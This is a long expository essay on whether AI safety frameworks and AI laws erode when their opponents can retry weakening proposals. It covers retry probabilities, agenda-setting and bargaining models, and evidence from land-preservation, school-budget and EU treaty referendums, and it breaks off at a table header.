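# Why AI safety commitments erode when weakening them can be retried indefinitely

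## The argument, its four premises and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

An AI safety commitment is a rule that limits how a developer may build, test or release its AI systems. Some are promises that companies make about their own conduct, and others are laws. A common worry is that neither kind lasts, because people who want a weaker rule can keep proposing one after each defeat, while people who want to keep the rule have to win every time. If a single loss is hard to reverse, the rule seems bound to be weakened eventually, even if it would comfortably survive any one vote.

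This argument is less robust than it sounds, because it depends on how the chance of weakening a commitment changes from one attempt to the next and on how easily the original can be restored.

### Safety frameworks and AI laws

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous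 capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Nine of METR's twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

Lawmakers have begun to build on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, as does the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI for companies that sign it. Developers may still change their frameworks. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), California requires developers to publish any materially modified framework with a justification within thirty days, and the EU code requires signatories to send each update to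 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU. The laws can change too. In the United States, much of the fight is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (Route Fifty, 2026) described the latest of several such efforts, a draft bill introduced that June that would allow preemption of state AI laws for three years.

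The status quo is the rule in force when someone makes a proposal. Loosening a rule means changing it to demand less of those it binds, and tightening it means changing it to demand more. One revision can do both. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough and added regular public reports on risk.

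### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four claims:

1. Proposals to loosen the rule are cheap to repeat.
2. Each proposal keeps a real chance of success.
3. A success is harder to undo than a failure.
4. Attempts to tighten the rule do not offset the loosening.

The premise that attempts can easily be repeated is most plausible for a company's own framework, since the company both writes the document and approves the changes. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite, defended it in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter on the post objected that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can simply change the commitment at any time. Yet the post is also evidence that loosening a commitment takes effort and hurts a company's reputation, which limits how often it can try. Karnofsky complains that many people see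 less binding revisions as "inherently dishonorable", and reports having pushed for the change for about a year. Williams and Freund add that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of the change.

A real chance of success means one that does not shrink toward zero as refusals accumulate. There is decent evidence on this from American municipal referendums on preserving open land. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied 1,640 of these referendums held between 1988 and 2012, comparing places where a first measure barely failed with places where it barely passed. The places where it barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums and pass about 0.28 more, and second attempts succeeded about half the time. But the people trying again wanted more protection, which shows that defenders of a rule can be persistent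 too and counts against the claim that tightening never offsets loosening.

The argument assumes that loosening a rule is hard to undo, partly because it changes the status quo. A proposer who fails to loosen the rule can try again, but once a proposal succeeds, its critics need enough agreement to change the rule back, and where several parties must consent, any one of them can block that. Some actions taken while the rule was loose also can't be reversed. A developer can restore a deleted paragraph in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are already public.

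A rule's defenders can propose strengthening it as persistently as its opponents propose weakening it. If they succeeded as often, and with changes as large, the rule would fluctuate but not weaken over time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure counts trivial and serious changes equally, but it is the kind of imbalance the argument requires.

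### Who has made the argument

Conservationists made the main parts of this argument decades ago. The economist John Krutilla argued that people can always develop a preserved landscape later, whereas development is irreversible, and he testified to that effect in the controversy over developing Hells Canyon on the Snake River, according to Resources' *Considering John Krutilla and the Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*. David Brower of the Sierra Club once said that no environmental victories are permanent. High Country News' *Power politics conservation style* reports the remark and takes it as a warning that opponents of development are underdogs in a war they will ultimately lose. The same article also counts 756 protected wilderness areas covering 109 million acres, which is some evidence against that pessimism.

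People have stated parts of the argument about AI, but nobody seems to have set out all four premises together. Gallagher comes closest in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Among the gaps in current law, Gallagher lists the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments "when they become inconvenient", and cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies. Both pieces attribute the weakening to commercial pressure, and neither considers the number of attempts. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, focuses on repetition. In November 2025, months after the Senate had rejected preemption 99–1, House Republicans were looking for another bill to carry it, and the group protested that "nothing has fundamentally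 changed" since the vote. This complaint covers the premise that retrying takes little effort, but not the one about what happens after a success.

### Independent attempts

Suppose each attempt to loosen a rule succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The rule survives one attempt with probability 1 − p and n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

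1 − (1 − p)^n

If a proposal has a 10% chance of succeeding each time it is tried (p = 0.1), the chance of at least one success is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20. That chance keeps rising towards certainty with further attempts, which is why the argument feels unanswerable.

The result depends heavily on p staying constant. If each failure instead halves the next attempt's chance of success, so that the chances run 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is only about 19%, even with infinitely many attempts. More than half of that comes from the first attempt.

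If the attempts are independent and each has a chance below 1, eventual success is certain if and only if the sum of the chances, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is infinite. The rule survives n attempts with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero and the rule eventually falls. If the sum is finite, the remaining chances from some point on total less than 1, so there is some probability that all of those attempts fail. The rule also has some probability of surviving the finitely many attempts before that point, so it may survive them all. A constant chance of 0.1 gives an infinite sum, so the rule is certain to fall eventually, but chances that start at 0.1 and halve with each attempt add up to only 0.2, so it may survive indefinitely.

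A rule that is certain to fall eventually can also last a very long time. Suppose the chance of success on the k-th attempt is 0.1/k, so that it falls to 0.05 on the second attempt and 0.01 on the tenth. The sum of these chances is infinite, so the rule must eventually fall. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance the rule has fallen is 31% after 20 attempts and only 53% after 1,000. At one attempt a year, that chance would take more than five centuries to reach 50%.

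### Attempts that share a cause

The most doubtful assumption is that the attempts are independent. The same committee, board or electorate often hears the same proposal again, and what led it to refuse the first time may still apply.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approver will never agree, and that a persuadable approver accepts each proposal with probability 0.2. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success, as before. But the chance of at least one success is now 45% after 10 attempts and 49% after 20, and it can never pass 50%. Ten refusals raise the probability that the approver will never agree from 50% to 90%, so the eleventh attempt has only about a 2% chance of success.

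If, as The Tech Oversight Project complained, nothing had changed since a 99–1 defeat, the sensible forecast for the next vote was another defeat. Failure can also make the next attempt harder. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that two pushes for preemption without a serious federal standard each provoked an uproar and held together a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the populist right and the left.

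The land referendums suggest the opposite, but for narrow defeats, where a different turnout might have changed the result. Gill and colleagues also found signs that voters responded well when proponents revised a measure before trying again. A proposer can therefore learn from a refusal, and can better apply what it learns if it controls the wording and timing of the next offer. In that case p may rise with each attempt. Counting attempts also ignores the margin of each defeat, although a narrow defeat and a heavy one are very different evidence about the next attempt.

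### When the old rule can come back

So far one success has ended the story. Suppose instead that in each period opponents loosen a tight rule with probability a, and defenders restore a loose one with probability b. In the long run the two flows must balance: the share of time the rule is tight, multiplied by a, equals the share of time it is loose, multiplied by b. Solving for the loose share gives

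share of time loose = a / (a + b)

The table shows what this implies for a rule that starts out tight.

| a (loosening) | b (restoration) | Share of time loose, long run | Chance of being loose after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 91% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 88% |

When b is zero, the process is a ratchet, meaning that moves in one direction persist and something blocks moves in the other. The earlier figure of 88% for 20 attempts relied on the unstated assumption that b = 0.

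If the chance of loosening the rule, a, stays at 0.1, the share of time the rule spends loose in the long run depends on the chance of restoring it, b. The rule is loose half the time when b is 0.1 and about nine-tenths of the time when b is 0.01. Dividing both probabilities by ten, from 0.1 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.001, leaves the long-run share unchanged, although the rule takes far longer to reach it. The long-run share therefore depends on the asymmetry between a and b, while the frequency of attempts affects only how quickly the rule gets there. A procedure that makes loosening and restoration harder by the same factor delays the erosion, which may be valuable, but doesn't change where the rule ends up.

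An exception that matters for AI arises when one period under the loose rule is enough to do irreversible harm. The share of time spent under the loose rule is then the wrong measure. The chance that the rule has been loose at least once is 1 − (1 − a)^n whatever the value of b, and prompt restoration helps only by shortening the exposure. Similarly, in Krutilla's canyon example, a valley that a dam floods for a single year does not count as preserved for the rest of the century.

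How large a and b are in real politics is an empirical question. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* compares American state-level referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, and finds that many policies stay in place, or stay out, for reasons unrelated to what the electorate currently wants. This supports the claim that a success sticks, but it fits the rest of the argument less well, because narrow failures stick too.

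### Three other ways for a rule to loosen

Writers on AI most often explain loosened rules by competition, which can weaken a rule through a single proposal, without anyone wearing down its defenders. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's main justification for the 2026 rewrite was a collective action problem: a developer that slows down alone falls behind, and less careful developers take the lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) places the same revision within a wider race to be first, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that commitments are under constant pressure to erode because rivals can spend less on safety. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions in some companies' frameworks that let a developer lower its protections once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker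 ones. One defection could then lead many other developers to lower their protections at once, or standards could slip in steps too small to notice. If competition is the cause, a law that binds every developer should help, but a limit on how often anyone may propose a change should have almost no effect.

A company may also loosen a rule because it learns that the rule was badly designed. Karnofsky gives this as the main reason for the 2026 rewrite. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause, and in a passage Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that language models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote the original in 2023, and can now browse the web and run code. By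 this reasoning, loosening a rule can improve it, and a rule that nobody could loosen would preserve the mistake. But a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to give the same explanation. Zhu notes that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without a record of what changed.

The people who approve the rule may also have undergone a lasting change in preferences. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, observes that the G7's Statement on AI for Prosperity never uses the word "safety". If governments have changed their minds, a looser rule passes quickly and the old one does not return because nobody in power wants it back. In the two-way model, both a change in preferences and a ratchet produce a high a and a low b, so the model can't distinguish between them.

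The explanations can also combine. A race between companies may make each attempt to loosen a rule more likely to succeed and discourage any one company from restoring its old rule alone. Unlike its rivals, the repetition argument predicts earlier, failed attempts at roughly the same loosening, with little change in the approver's aims, knowledge or competitive position between the failures and the success. It also predicts that the loosened rule will outlast the support that got it approved. A framework that a company loosens on the first attempt is no evidence for the argument. Karnofsky's year of pushing could be an example of persistence succeeding, but only if Anthropic turned down much the same proposal along the way.

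## Agenda setters and the value of a second proposal

A proposal's chance of success depends partly on what it asks for, which is chosen by the agenda setter, the person or body that decides what to propose and when. A manager who drafts changes to a company's safety framework for the board to accept or refuse is an agenda setter, and so is a committee that sends bills to a legislature that cannot amend them. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much a setter gains from controlling the proposal, and how much more it gains from being able to propose again after a defeat. A second proposal is worth less than the repetition argument implies. If the approver thinks ahead, being able to make one is sometimes worth nothing and can even leave the setter worse off.

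### A single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

The standard model of agenda setting, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), is about public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible but needs local voters to approve the budget. Only the official can make a proposal, so voters choose between that budget and the reversion point, the spending level that applies if they reject it. The law sets the reversion point, for example at last year's spending or at zero. The model assumes that there is one vote, everyone turns out, and the official knows exactly what voters want.

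The same reasoning works for a safety rule. Possible versions of the rule lie on a scale of laxity from 0, the strictest, to 100, no rule. The setter wants the laxest rule it can get. The approver has an ideal point and likes a rule less the further it is from that point in either direction. If the ideal point is 30 and the status quo, which is also the reversion point, is 10, refusing a proposal leaves the approver with a rule 20 points stricter than it wants. It will therefore accept a rule up to 20 points laxer than it wants, so the setter proposes 50. If the status quo were 25, refusing would leave the approver with a rule only 5 points too strict, and the setter could get no more than 35.

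In general, if the approver's ideal point is v and the status quo q is stricter than that, the laxest rule the approver will accept is

2v − q

The setter loosens the rule by 2(v − q), twice the gap between the existing rule and the one the approver wants, so the rule that started out stricter, at 10, ends up laxer. Romer and Rosenthal prove the equivalent for budgets. As long as the reversion point is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the spending that voters approve, and can raise it. Most voters may therefore be better off if the superintendent can levy some tax without their approval, because the superintendent can no longer threaten them with having no schools.

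A rule is therefore most exposed to weakening when it is much stricter than its approver wants. If the rule and the approver's ideal point are both at 10, no loosening passes, however often anyone proposes it. If the approver's ideal drifts to 15, the approver will accept 20, so the setter can loosen the rule by twice the gap between the rule and that ideal. A company that promises more than its leaders believe in, perhaps to win goodwill, gives a good deal of leverage to whoever later drafts the replacement.

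The model fits badly with the common picture of a rule that erodes in many small steps. Suppose the setter first moves the rule from 10 to 20. Refusing a further change is now less bad for the approver, so it will accept nothing beyond 40, and the setter ends up 10 points short of the 50 it could have had by asking at the start. Once the rule is laxer than 30, the approver's ideal point, no further loosening passes. Erosion can continue only if the approver's ideal point keeps moving or the approver fails to notice small changes, and the model includes neither possibility.

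The agenda-setter model does explain why a loosened rule might stay loose. An approver stuck with a rule at 50 would like to return to 30, but it cannot propose that, and the setter has no reason to. The chance of restoration, b in the two-way model, is then zero. This depends entirely on the setter's monopoly over proposals. The model does not fit a legislature in which any member can introduce a bill. It also does not fit a company whose executives both draft and approve the framework, since they have nobody to bargain with and can move the rule straight to their own ideal point.

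### Adding a second proposal

A second proposal can help the setter only when the setter is unsure what the approver wants. A setter who knows can use the first proposal to get the most the approver would accept.

Suppose the status quo is still 10, and the approver is either permissive (ideal point 30) with probability 0.4 or strict (ideal point 20) with probability 0.6. In a single vote, a permissive approver would accept anything up to 50, and a strict one anything up to 30. The setter wants the largest expected increase in laxity.

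With one proposal, the setter offers 30, which either type of approver accepts, for a certain increase of 20. Offering 50 would yield a smaller expected increase, 0.4 × 40 = 16, because only a permissive approver accepts it.

Now allow two proposals, and suppose the approver is naive, meaning that it judges each one as if it were the last. The setter offers 50 and, if refused, comes back with 30. A permissive approver accepts 50 and a strict one waits for 30, so the expected increase is

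0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28

The refusal costs the setter nothing, and it reveals that the approver is strict.

A permissive approver that thinks ahead will refuse 50 if it loses nothing by waiting, because it can see that refusing leads to an offer of 30, the rule it wants most. It would refuse 45 or 35 for the same reason. A threat by the setter to repeat the offer of 50 would not be credible. If both kinds of approver refuse the first offer, the setter learns nothing from the refusal, so the odds are still 0.4 and 30 is still the better final offer. The setter ends up with 30 whichever approver it faces, an increase of 20, so it gains nothing from having a second proposal.

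The answer changes if the strict approver is even stricter, with an ideal point of 15, and accepts nothing beyond 20. With one proposal, the setter can offer 20 for a certain increase of 10 or 50 for an expected increase of 16, so it offers 50.

With two proposals, the setter's fallback is an offer of 20, and a permissive approver finds 20 too strict by 10 points. To avoid it, that approver will accept a first offer that is too lax by as much as 10 points, which is 40. The setter therefore offers 40 and then 20:

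0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18

The fallback is credible here because a permissive approver would have accepted 40. Anyone who refuses 40 must be strict, and a strict approver will accept at most 20.

The table gives the expected increase in laxity for both versions of the example, including the naive approver's result when the strict ideal is 15 (an offer of 50, then 20).

| Strict approver's ideal point | One proposal | Two proposals, naive approver | Two proposals, foresighted approver |
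|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| 15 | 16 | 22 | 18 |

A little algebra shows when the second chance helps. Let H be the largest increase a permissive approver would accept in a single vote, L the largest a strict one would accept, and p the probability that the approver is permissive. One proposal is worth either L or pH, whichever is greater. A foresighted permissive approver who expects the fallback offer will accept a first increase of up to H − L, so offering that and then L is worth

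p(H − L) + (1 − p)L

This beats L only if H is more than twice L, and it beats pH only if p is below one half. Evdokimov (2022) proves in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* that these are the exact conditions under which a second proposal helps a patient setter facing a single patient approver. In the example, H is 40. With a strict ideal of 20, L is 20, exactly half of H, so a second proposal gains the setter nothing. With a strict ideal of 15, L is 10, so a second proposal can help.

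Retrying therefore helps the setter against a foresighted approver only when the setter is very unsure what the approver wants and thinks the approver is more likely to be strict than permissive. Even then, the setter gains 2 points in the example, compared with 6 if the approver is naive.

### Why a later offer weakens an earlier one

The agenda setter's problem also arises in monopoly pricing. In 1972 Ronald Coase considered a monopolist that sells a durable good. Once the keenest buyers have paid a high price, the seller will want to cut it to reach everyone else. The keen buyers expect this, so they wait. Because the seller cannot commit to keeping the price high, it cannot charge a high price now. This claim is known as the Coase conjecture, and economists proved a version of it for bargaining in the 1980s. If a seller can keep making offers to a buyer whose valuation it does not know,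 and both are patient, the seller gets roughly the lowest price that the buyer might have been willing to pay.

A setter that keeps revising its proposal can be in the same position, as it is when the strict ideal point is 20. But while a buyer always prefers a lower price, an approver doesn't always prefer a stricter rule. The setter responds to a refusal by proposing a stricter rule, much as a seller would lower the price. That rule may be stricter than a permissive approver wants, so the approver accepts a laxer one now to avoid the risk. Evdokimov identifies this as the reason the conjecture can fail in bargaining over policy.

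A setter limited to two proposals is a special case, because the second is an ultimatum. The repetition argument concerns unlimited attempts, which Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) analysed in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. They found that a setter who can propose forever may do badly, as Coase would predict, or may do very well by "leapfrogging", which means starting with an offer so modest that only a strict approver would accept it.

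Their two-type example fits easily on the laxity scale. The status quo is again 10, but the setter now has an ideal point, 60, and wants nothing laxer. The approver's ideal point is 40 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 30. In a single vote, the setter would offer 60. Only the more permissive approver would accept, so the expected increase would be 0.9 × 50 = 45.

Suppose instead that the setter can keep making proposals. If its offers only get stricter, the permissive approver holds out for 50, the most that a strict approver would accept. The setter can then expect an increase of no more than about 40, which is 5 points less than if it could not retry.

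To leapfrog, the setter opens with an offer just under 20. A strict approver accepts because it expects the setter to demand 60 forever if it refuses, which would leave the rule at 10. A permissive approver refuses because a rule just under 20 is slightly further from its ideal than 60 is. The setter learns from the refusal that the approver is permissive, so it can insist on 60 and has no reason to compromise. The expected increase is about 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46.

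In the general version of the model, with a range of possible approvers, falling offers and leapfrogging can both be equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course if the other doesn't. The outcome depends on what the two sides expect of each other, which Ali and colleagues call a norm. Repeated proposals always help the setter under a norm that favours it, but under an unfavourable norm it might have preferred to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A board has good reason to refuse a draft if it expects a milder one after each refusal, but much less reason if it expects the same draft again.

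### What voters foresee, and what the setter can learn

Boards and electorates have many members, who may not think ahead. The earliest model of repeated votes assumed that they do not. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that in the 1979 sequel to the school-budget model, voters ignore the possibility of another proposal, and the setter is uncertain only about who will turn out. As with a naive approver, the setter's best plan is to ask for a lot at first, in case turnout is favourable, and for less as its remaining chances run out.

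*Strategic voting in repeated referenda* (Morton 1988), by contrast, models voters as foresighted, and neither they nor the bureaucrat who makes the proposals know how preferences are distributed. A foresighted voter wants both to affect the current result and to influence the next offer by making the electorate look stricter than it is. Evdokimov notes that Morton discusses the conflict between these motives but assumes that the wish to affect the current result dominates.

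In 2019, Rosenthal and Zame compared naive voters with sophisticated ones, though they analyzed sophistication only for a single voter. They also gave equal weight to the periods before and after the second proposal, so a voter who refuses the first offer must live with the old rule for half of the time that counts. In the example where the strict ideal point is 20, a permissive approver would accept a first offer of up to 40 under this weighting, while a perfectly patient one would accept no more than 30. Evdokimov objects that equal weighting obscures the forces behind the Coase conjecture, which is about patient players, and so lets patience vary. The impatient case may be the relevant one for AI companies, since an approver who believes that rivals are pulling ahead will see every month under a strict rule as a serious loss.

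The setter may also see how many people voted against its first proposal, not just that the proposal lost. In Chen's *Sequential agenda setting with strategic and informative voting* (2023), which first circulated in 2020, voters know their own preferences and use the first vote to signal them. The more of them vote No, the more the setter concedes in its second proposal. Chen finds that the second chance makes the setter better off and makes change more likely. The voters can gain too, if the voting rule constrains the setter enough. Chen considers only equilibria in which everyone whose ideal point lies beyond some threshold votes Yes to the first proposal. Evdokimov drops that restriction and lets voters discuss their strategies with one another, but assumes a simpler kind of uncertainty, in which the voters know which of two states the world is in and the setter does not.

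In Evdokimov's version, requiring more votes to approve a change can, under some conditions, increase the setter's expected gain, so a higher threshold may not protect a rule. With a higher threshold, the setter's fallback proposal has to satisfy a stricter voter. That makes the fallback less attractive to permissive voters, so they accept more in the first round. The setter still never does better than it would if one vote were enough. Evdokimov also predicts higher school budgets where officials can hold a second vote, as in New York, than where they can't, but does not test this.

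### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offers better evidence, because its school districts could hold several votes on the same budget and their reversion points had little to do with current needs. According to Romer and Rosenthal, state law let each district spend a certain amount without asking voters, based on its 1916 spending plus 6% for each year since. This was enough to run the schools in some districts but not in others, and in a few districts failed votes closed the schools for months.

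Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Sixty-nine passed a budget at the first vote. Of the other 42, 25 passed one at the second vote, 13 at the third and the last 4 at the fourth. The success rate was 62% on the first attempt, 60% on the second and 76% on the third. These rates don't show the decline that would let a rule survive repeated attempts indefinitely.

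To find out what drove these results, the study estimated six equations together, one for the size of the proposal and one for the vote in each of the first three rounds. Officials proposed about 14% more where the reversion was just below $211 per student, roughly the amount needed to keep schools open, than where it was just above. This fits the idea that setters exploit a bad reversion. Above the threshold, however, proposals rose slightly with the reversion, whereas the full-information model predicts that they fall. Voters also behaved as if state aid did not exist, which made the reversion look worse to them than it was and helped the officials further.

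In an average district, proposing $50 per student too much would reduce the expected Yes vote at the first election from 53.5% to 44.6%. One would expect officials who had just lost to ask for less the next time.

Officials barely lowered their proposals for the second vote. Among the 42 districts that voted again, 16 resubmitted the same figure and 3 asked for slightly more. Of the 23 that asked for less, only 10 cut the proposal by more than 2%. The average fell from $985 per student to $973. The study measured learning on a scale from 0, where officials ignore the result of the previous vote, to 1, where they fully correct their proposal in response. The estimate was 0.22, with an equally large standard error, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few repeat votes, it is also compatible with learning as high as about 0.65. Ladha and colleagues doubt that more data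 would have revealed much, because the second proposals were so close to the first. They also found no evidence that officials planned a declining sequence of proposals, the strategy recommended in the 1979 model.

So officials usually proposed nearly the same budget again, and it usually passed. The most likely reason is that different people voted. Turnout tended to be higher when the budget passed than at the first vote. In a Michigan district that Rubinfeld surveyed in the 1970s, an identical second proposal passed when more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, No votes fell even as turnout rose, which suggests that some people changed their minds as school closure came nearer.

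This supports the premise that a retried proposal keeps a real chance of success, and it weakens the assumption that setters must make concessions to win. But each refusal was more alarming than the last because schools might close. When an attempt to loosen an AI rule fails, the existing rule usually stays in force, and those who refused once have no new reason to give in.

### When the setter can reopen a matter after winning

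In all these models, the game ends the first time a proposal is accepted. In practice, a setter that has loosened a framework can propose loosening it again. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, show that this extra power can leave the setter worse off.

In their example, three players divide ten indivisible units of benefit by majority vote, and only player 1 can make proposals. The status quo gives them 3, 3 and 4. If the decision were final, player 1 would propose 7, 3 and 0. Player 2 would be no worse off and would vote for it, giving player 1 a majority.

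If player 1 can reopen the question, player 2 should reject a division of 7, 3 and 0. Once that division passes, player 3 has nothing to lose and will not oppose a new proposal of 10, 0 and 0, which leaves player 2 with nothing as well. Player 2 should also reject 5, 3 and 2, because once it passed, player 1 could propose 6, 2 and 2, which takes one unit from player 2 and none from player 3. Player 2 is safe only as long as player 3 has at least as much to lose. The most that player 1 can pass is therefore 4, 3 and 3, a gain of one unit, compared with four if the first vote were final.

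Like Coase's seller, the setter is worse off because it cannot commit to never reopening the matter. The voters protect one another's shares, even if they don't care about fairness or each other, because each voter's own share is safer while the others keep theirs.

Something similar may hold together coalitions that defend AI laws. A deal that kept child-safety rules and removed everything else would not hurt child-safety groups today, but they would lose the allies they would need when a later bill targeted their own provisions. This protection does not cover irreversible decisions. Diermeier and Fong point out that nobody has a reason to defend others against a setter who cannot propose again, and they expect setters to be strongest on once-and-for-all choices such as going to war. Permission to publish a model's weights is another such choice. The protection also requires several voters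 with separate things to lose. A single approver who judges a rule only by how lax it is has no one to protect, so the power to reopen the rule makes no difference.

It is unclear how robust this restraint is. It depends partly on who may propose. In an earlier draft, Diermeier and Fong contrast their result with a model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in which enough different players get a turn over a fixed number of rounds and the last proposer has almost dictatorial power. The restraint also depends on the units being indivisible. Diermeier and Fong call this assumption critical to their main results, but consider it harmless because real budgets have a smallest unit too. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for richer sets of policies. A single setter that makes one proposal after another, each fitted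 to the status quo that the last vote produced, gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever it starts and however far ahead the voters look. A safety framework has dozens of provisions, and a drafter can word each of them in countless ways, so it looks more like this setting than like ten units shared among three players. A framework's defenders should therefore probably not count on approvers to protect one another.

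## What happens when voters are asked again

Electorates provide the best evidence on whether a rejected proposal still has a real chance of passing, because many of them vote on similar questions more than once and the counts are exact. The evidence supports this for proposals that were narrowly defeated. There is much less evidence on heavily defeated proposals, because proposers rarely retry them.

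### Land preservation

Gill and colleagues used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares towns that narrowly rejected a land-preservation measure with towns that narrowly approved one. Comparing all towns would mislead, since a town that votes 70% for buying farmland differs in many ways from one that votes 30%. But a town where a measure gets 49.5% is probably much like a town where it gets 50.5%, and bad weather could have swapped the two results. If these towns behave differently after the vote, the result itself is the likely cause.

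Gill and colleagues relate the number of later referendums to the margin of an earlier one, fit a curve on each side of the passing threshold, and measure the jump between the curves at the threshold. The margin is the distance from the vote share each place requires, since some require 60% or two-thirds. The data cover 1,031 municipalities, 351 of which voted more than once. Municipalities on either side of the threshold had similar social and economic characteristics, and results did not bunch on one side, which might have suggested manipulation.

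Over five years, towns that narrowly lost a referendum held about half a referendum more on average than towns that narrowly won, and most of that gap, about 0.3, appeared in the first year. Gill and colleagues take the five-year results to mean that nearly half of the narrow losers try again and over a quarter succeed. But the study measures only the difference between the groups, so part of the gap may come from winners that got their money and stopped asking. By the researchers' interpretation, most narrow defeats still stood after five years, and conservation funding in the losing towns never caught up.

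About half of second attempts succeed, compared with roughly three-quarters of all referendums. An earlier rejection is therefore a bad sign for a proposal, but many proposals still pass on the second vote.

Proponents followed no consistent plan when they revised a measure. Those who had lost cut the amount per resident by about 40% relative to those who had won, but among close votes the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Most repeat referendums kept the same method of raising money (86%) and the same kind of date (68%). A fifth of the losers moved the vote to November of a presidential election year, when turnout is higher, and support tended to rise after the move.

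Narrow losers who tried again improved their margin by 10.7 points on average. Perhaps voters warm to a cause they see repeatedly. Or the first result may have been unusually low by chance. Margins tend to be around 10 points in favour, so a town that narrowly refuses one measure will probably be closer to that level next time. Narrow winners also gained, by 4.4 points, which fits either explanation. If exposure wins people over, each attempt to weaken a rule makes the next one easier. But if the first No was due to chance, a second vote only reveals an existing majority, and a rule with majority support is at less risk, although it could still lose a vote by chance.

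The data also do not show whether a second vote concerned the same piece of land. When a town bought a farm, or the right to build on it, the purchase was hard to undo, so protection accumulated as supporters kept trying.

### School budgets in New York

New York's school districts put their budgets to a vote each May, and a district that loses may hold one more vote in June. From 2015 to 2019, according to Evdokimov, voters rejected between 0.7% and 2.4% of first proposals each year, and between 16.7% and 33.3% of revised ones. The second range leaves out 2017, when all five revised budgets passed, as NYSSBA's *School Budget Revote Success Rates* shows. (NYSSBA is the state's association of school boards.)

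Over the five years, voters rejected 52 of 3,379 first budgets, or 1.5%, based on the totals in NYSSBA's *School Budget Vote Adoption Trends*. They approved 41 of the 51 budgets that went to a second vote and rejected 10, or 20%. A budget was therefore about thirteen times as likely to fail on a second vote as on a first, which is strong evidence against treating attempts as independent.

School officials in New York often made real concessions before asking voters again. All 24 districts whose budgets failed in May 2025 held a second vote, and 21 of the budgets passed, according to *21 of 24 school budgets pass on revote* (Heiser, 2025). Seventeen of the 24 districts had originally needed a 60% majority because they wanted to raise property taxes beyond a state limit. Only six of those tried to exceed the limit again, and five won. A year later, the Odessa-Montour district cut its proposed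 tax increase from nearly 13% to 6.2% and won by 279 votes to 91, according to *Revised School Budgets Pass in Prattsburgh, Odessa-Montour* (Finger Lakes Daily News). *New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes* (Belmont, 2026) reports that 82% of second votes across the state passed that June.

As in Oregon, refusing twice carries a penalty. A district that loses its second vote must adopt a contingency budget, which Evdokimov describes as allowing no increase in spending over the previous year. Someone who voted No in May to get a smaller increase may well prefer the revised budget to no increase.

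### Three treaties and six votes

Major European Union treaties take effect only if every member state ratifies them. Three times, a government whose voters had rejected a treaty held a second referendum within a year and a half and won. Denmark did this with the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and Ireland did it with the Nice and Lisbon treaties, which changed how the EU makes decisions.

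A side's percentage of the votes cast can change because people changed their minds or because different people voted, so the table also shows each side's share of all eligible voters.

| Vote | Turnout | Yes, share of votes | Yes, share of electorate | No, share of electorate |
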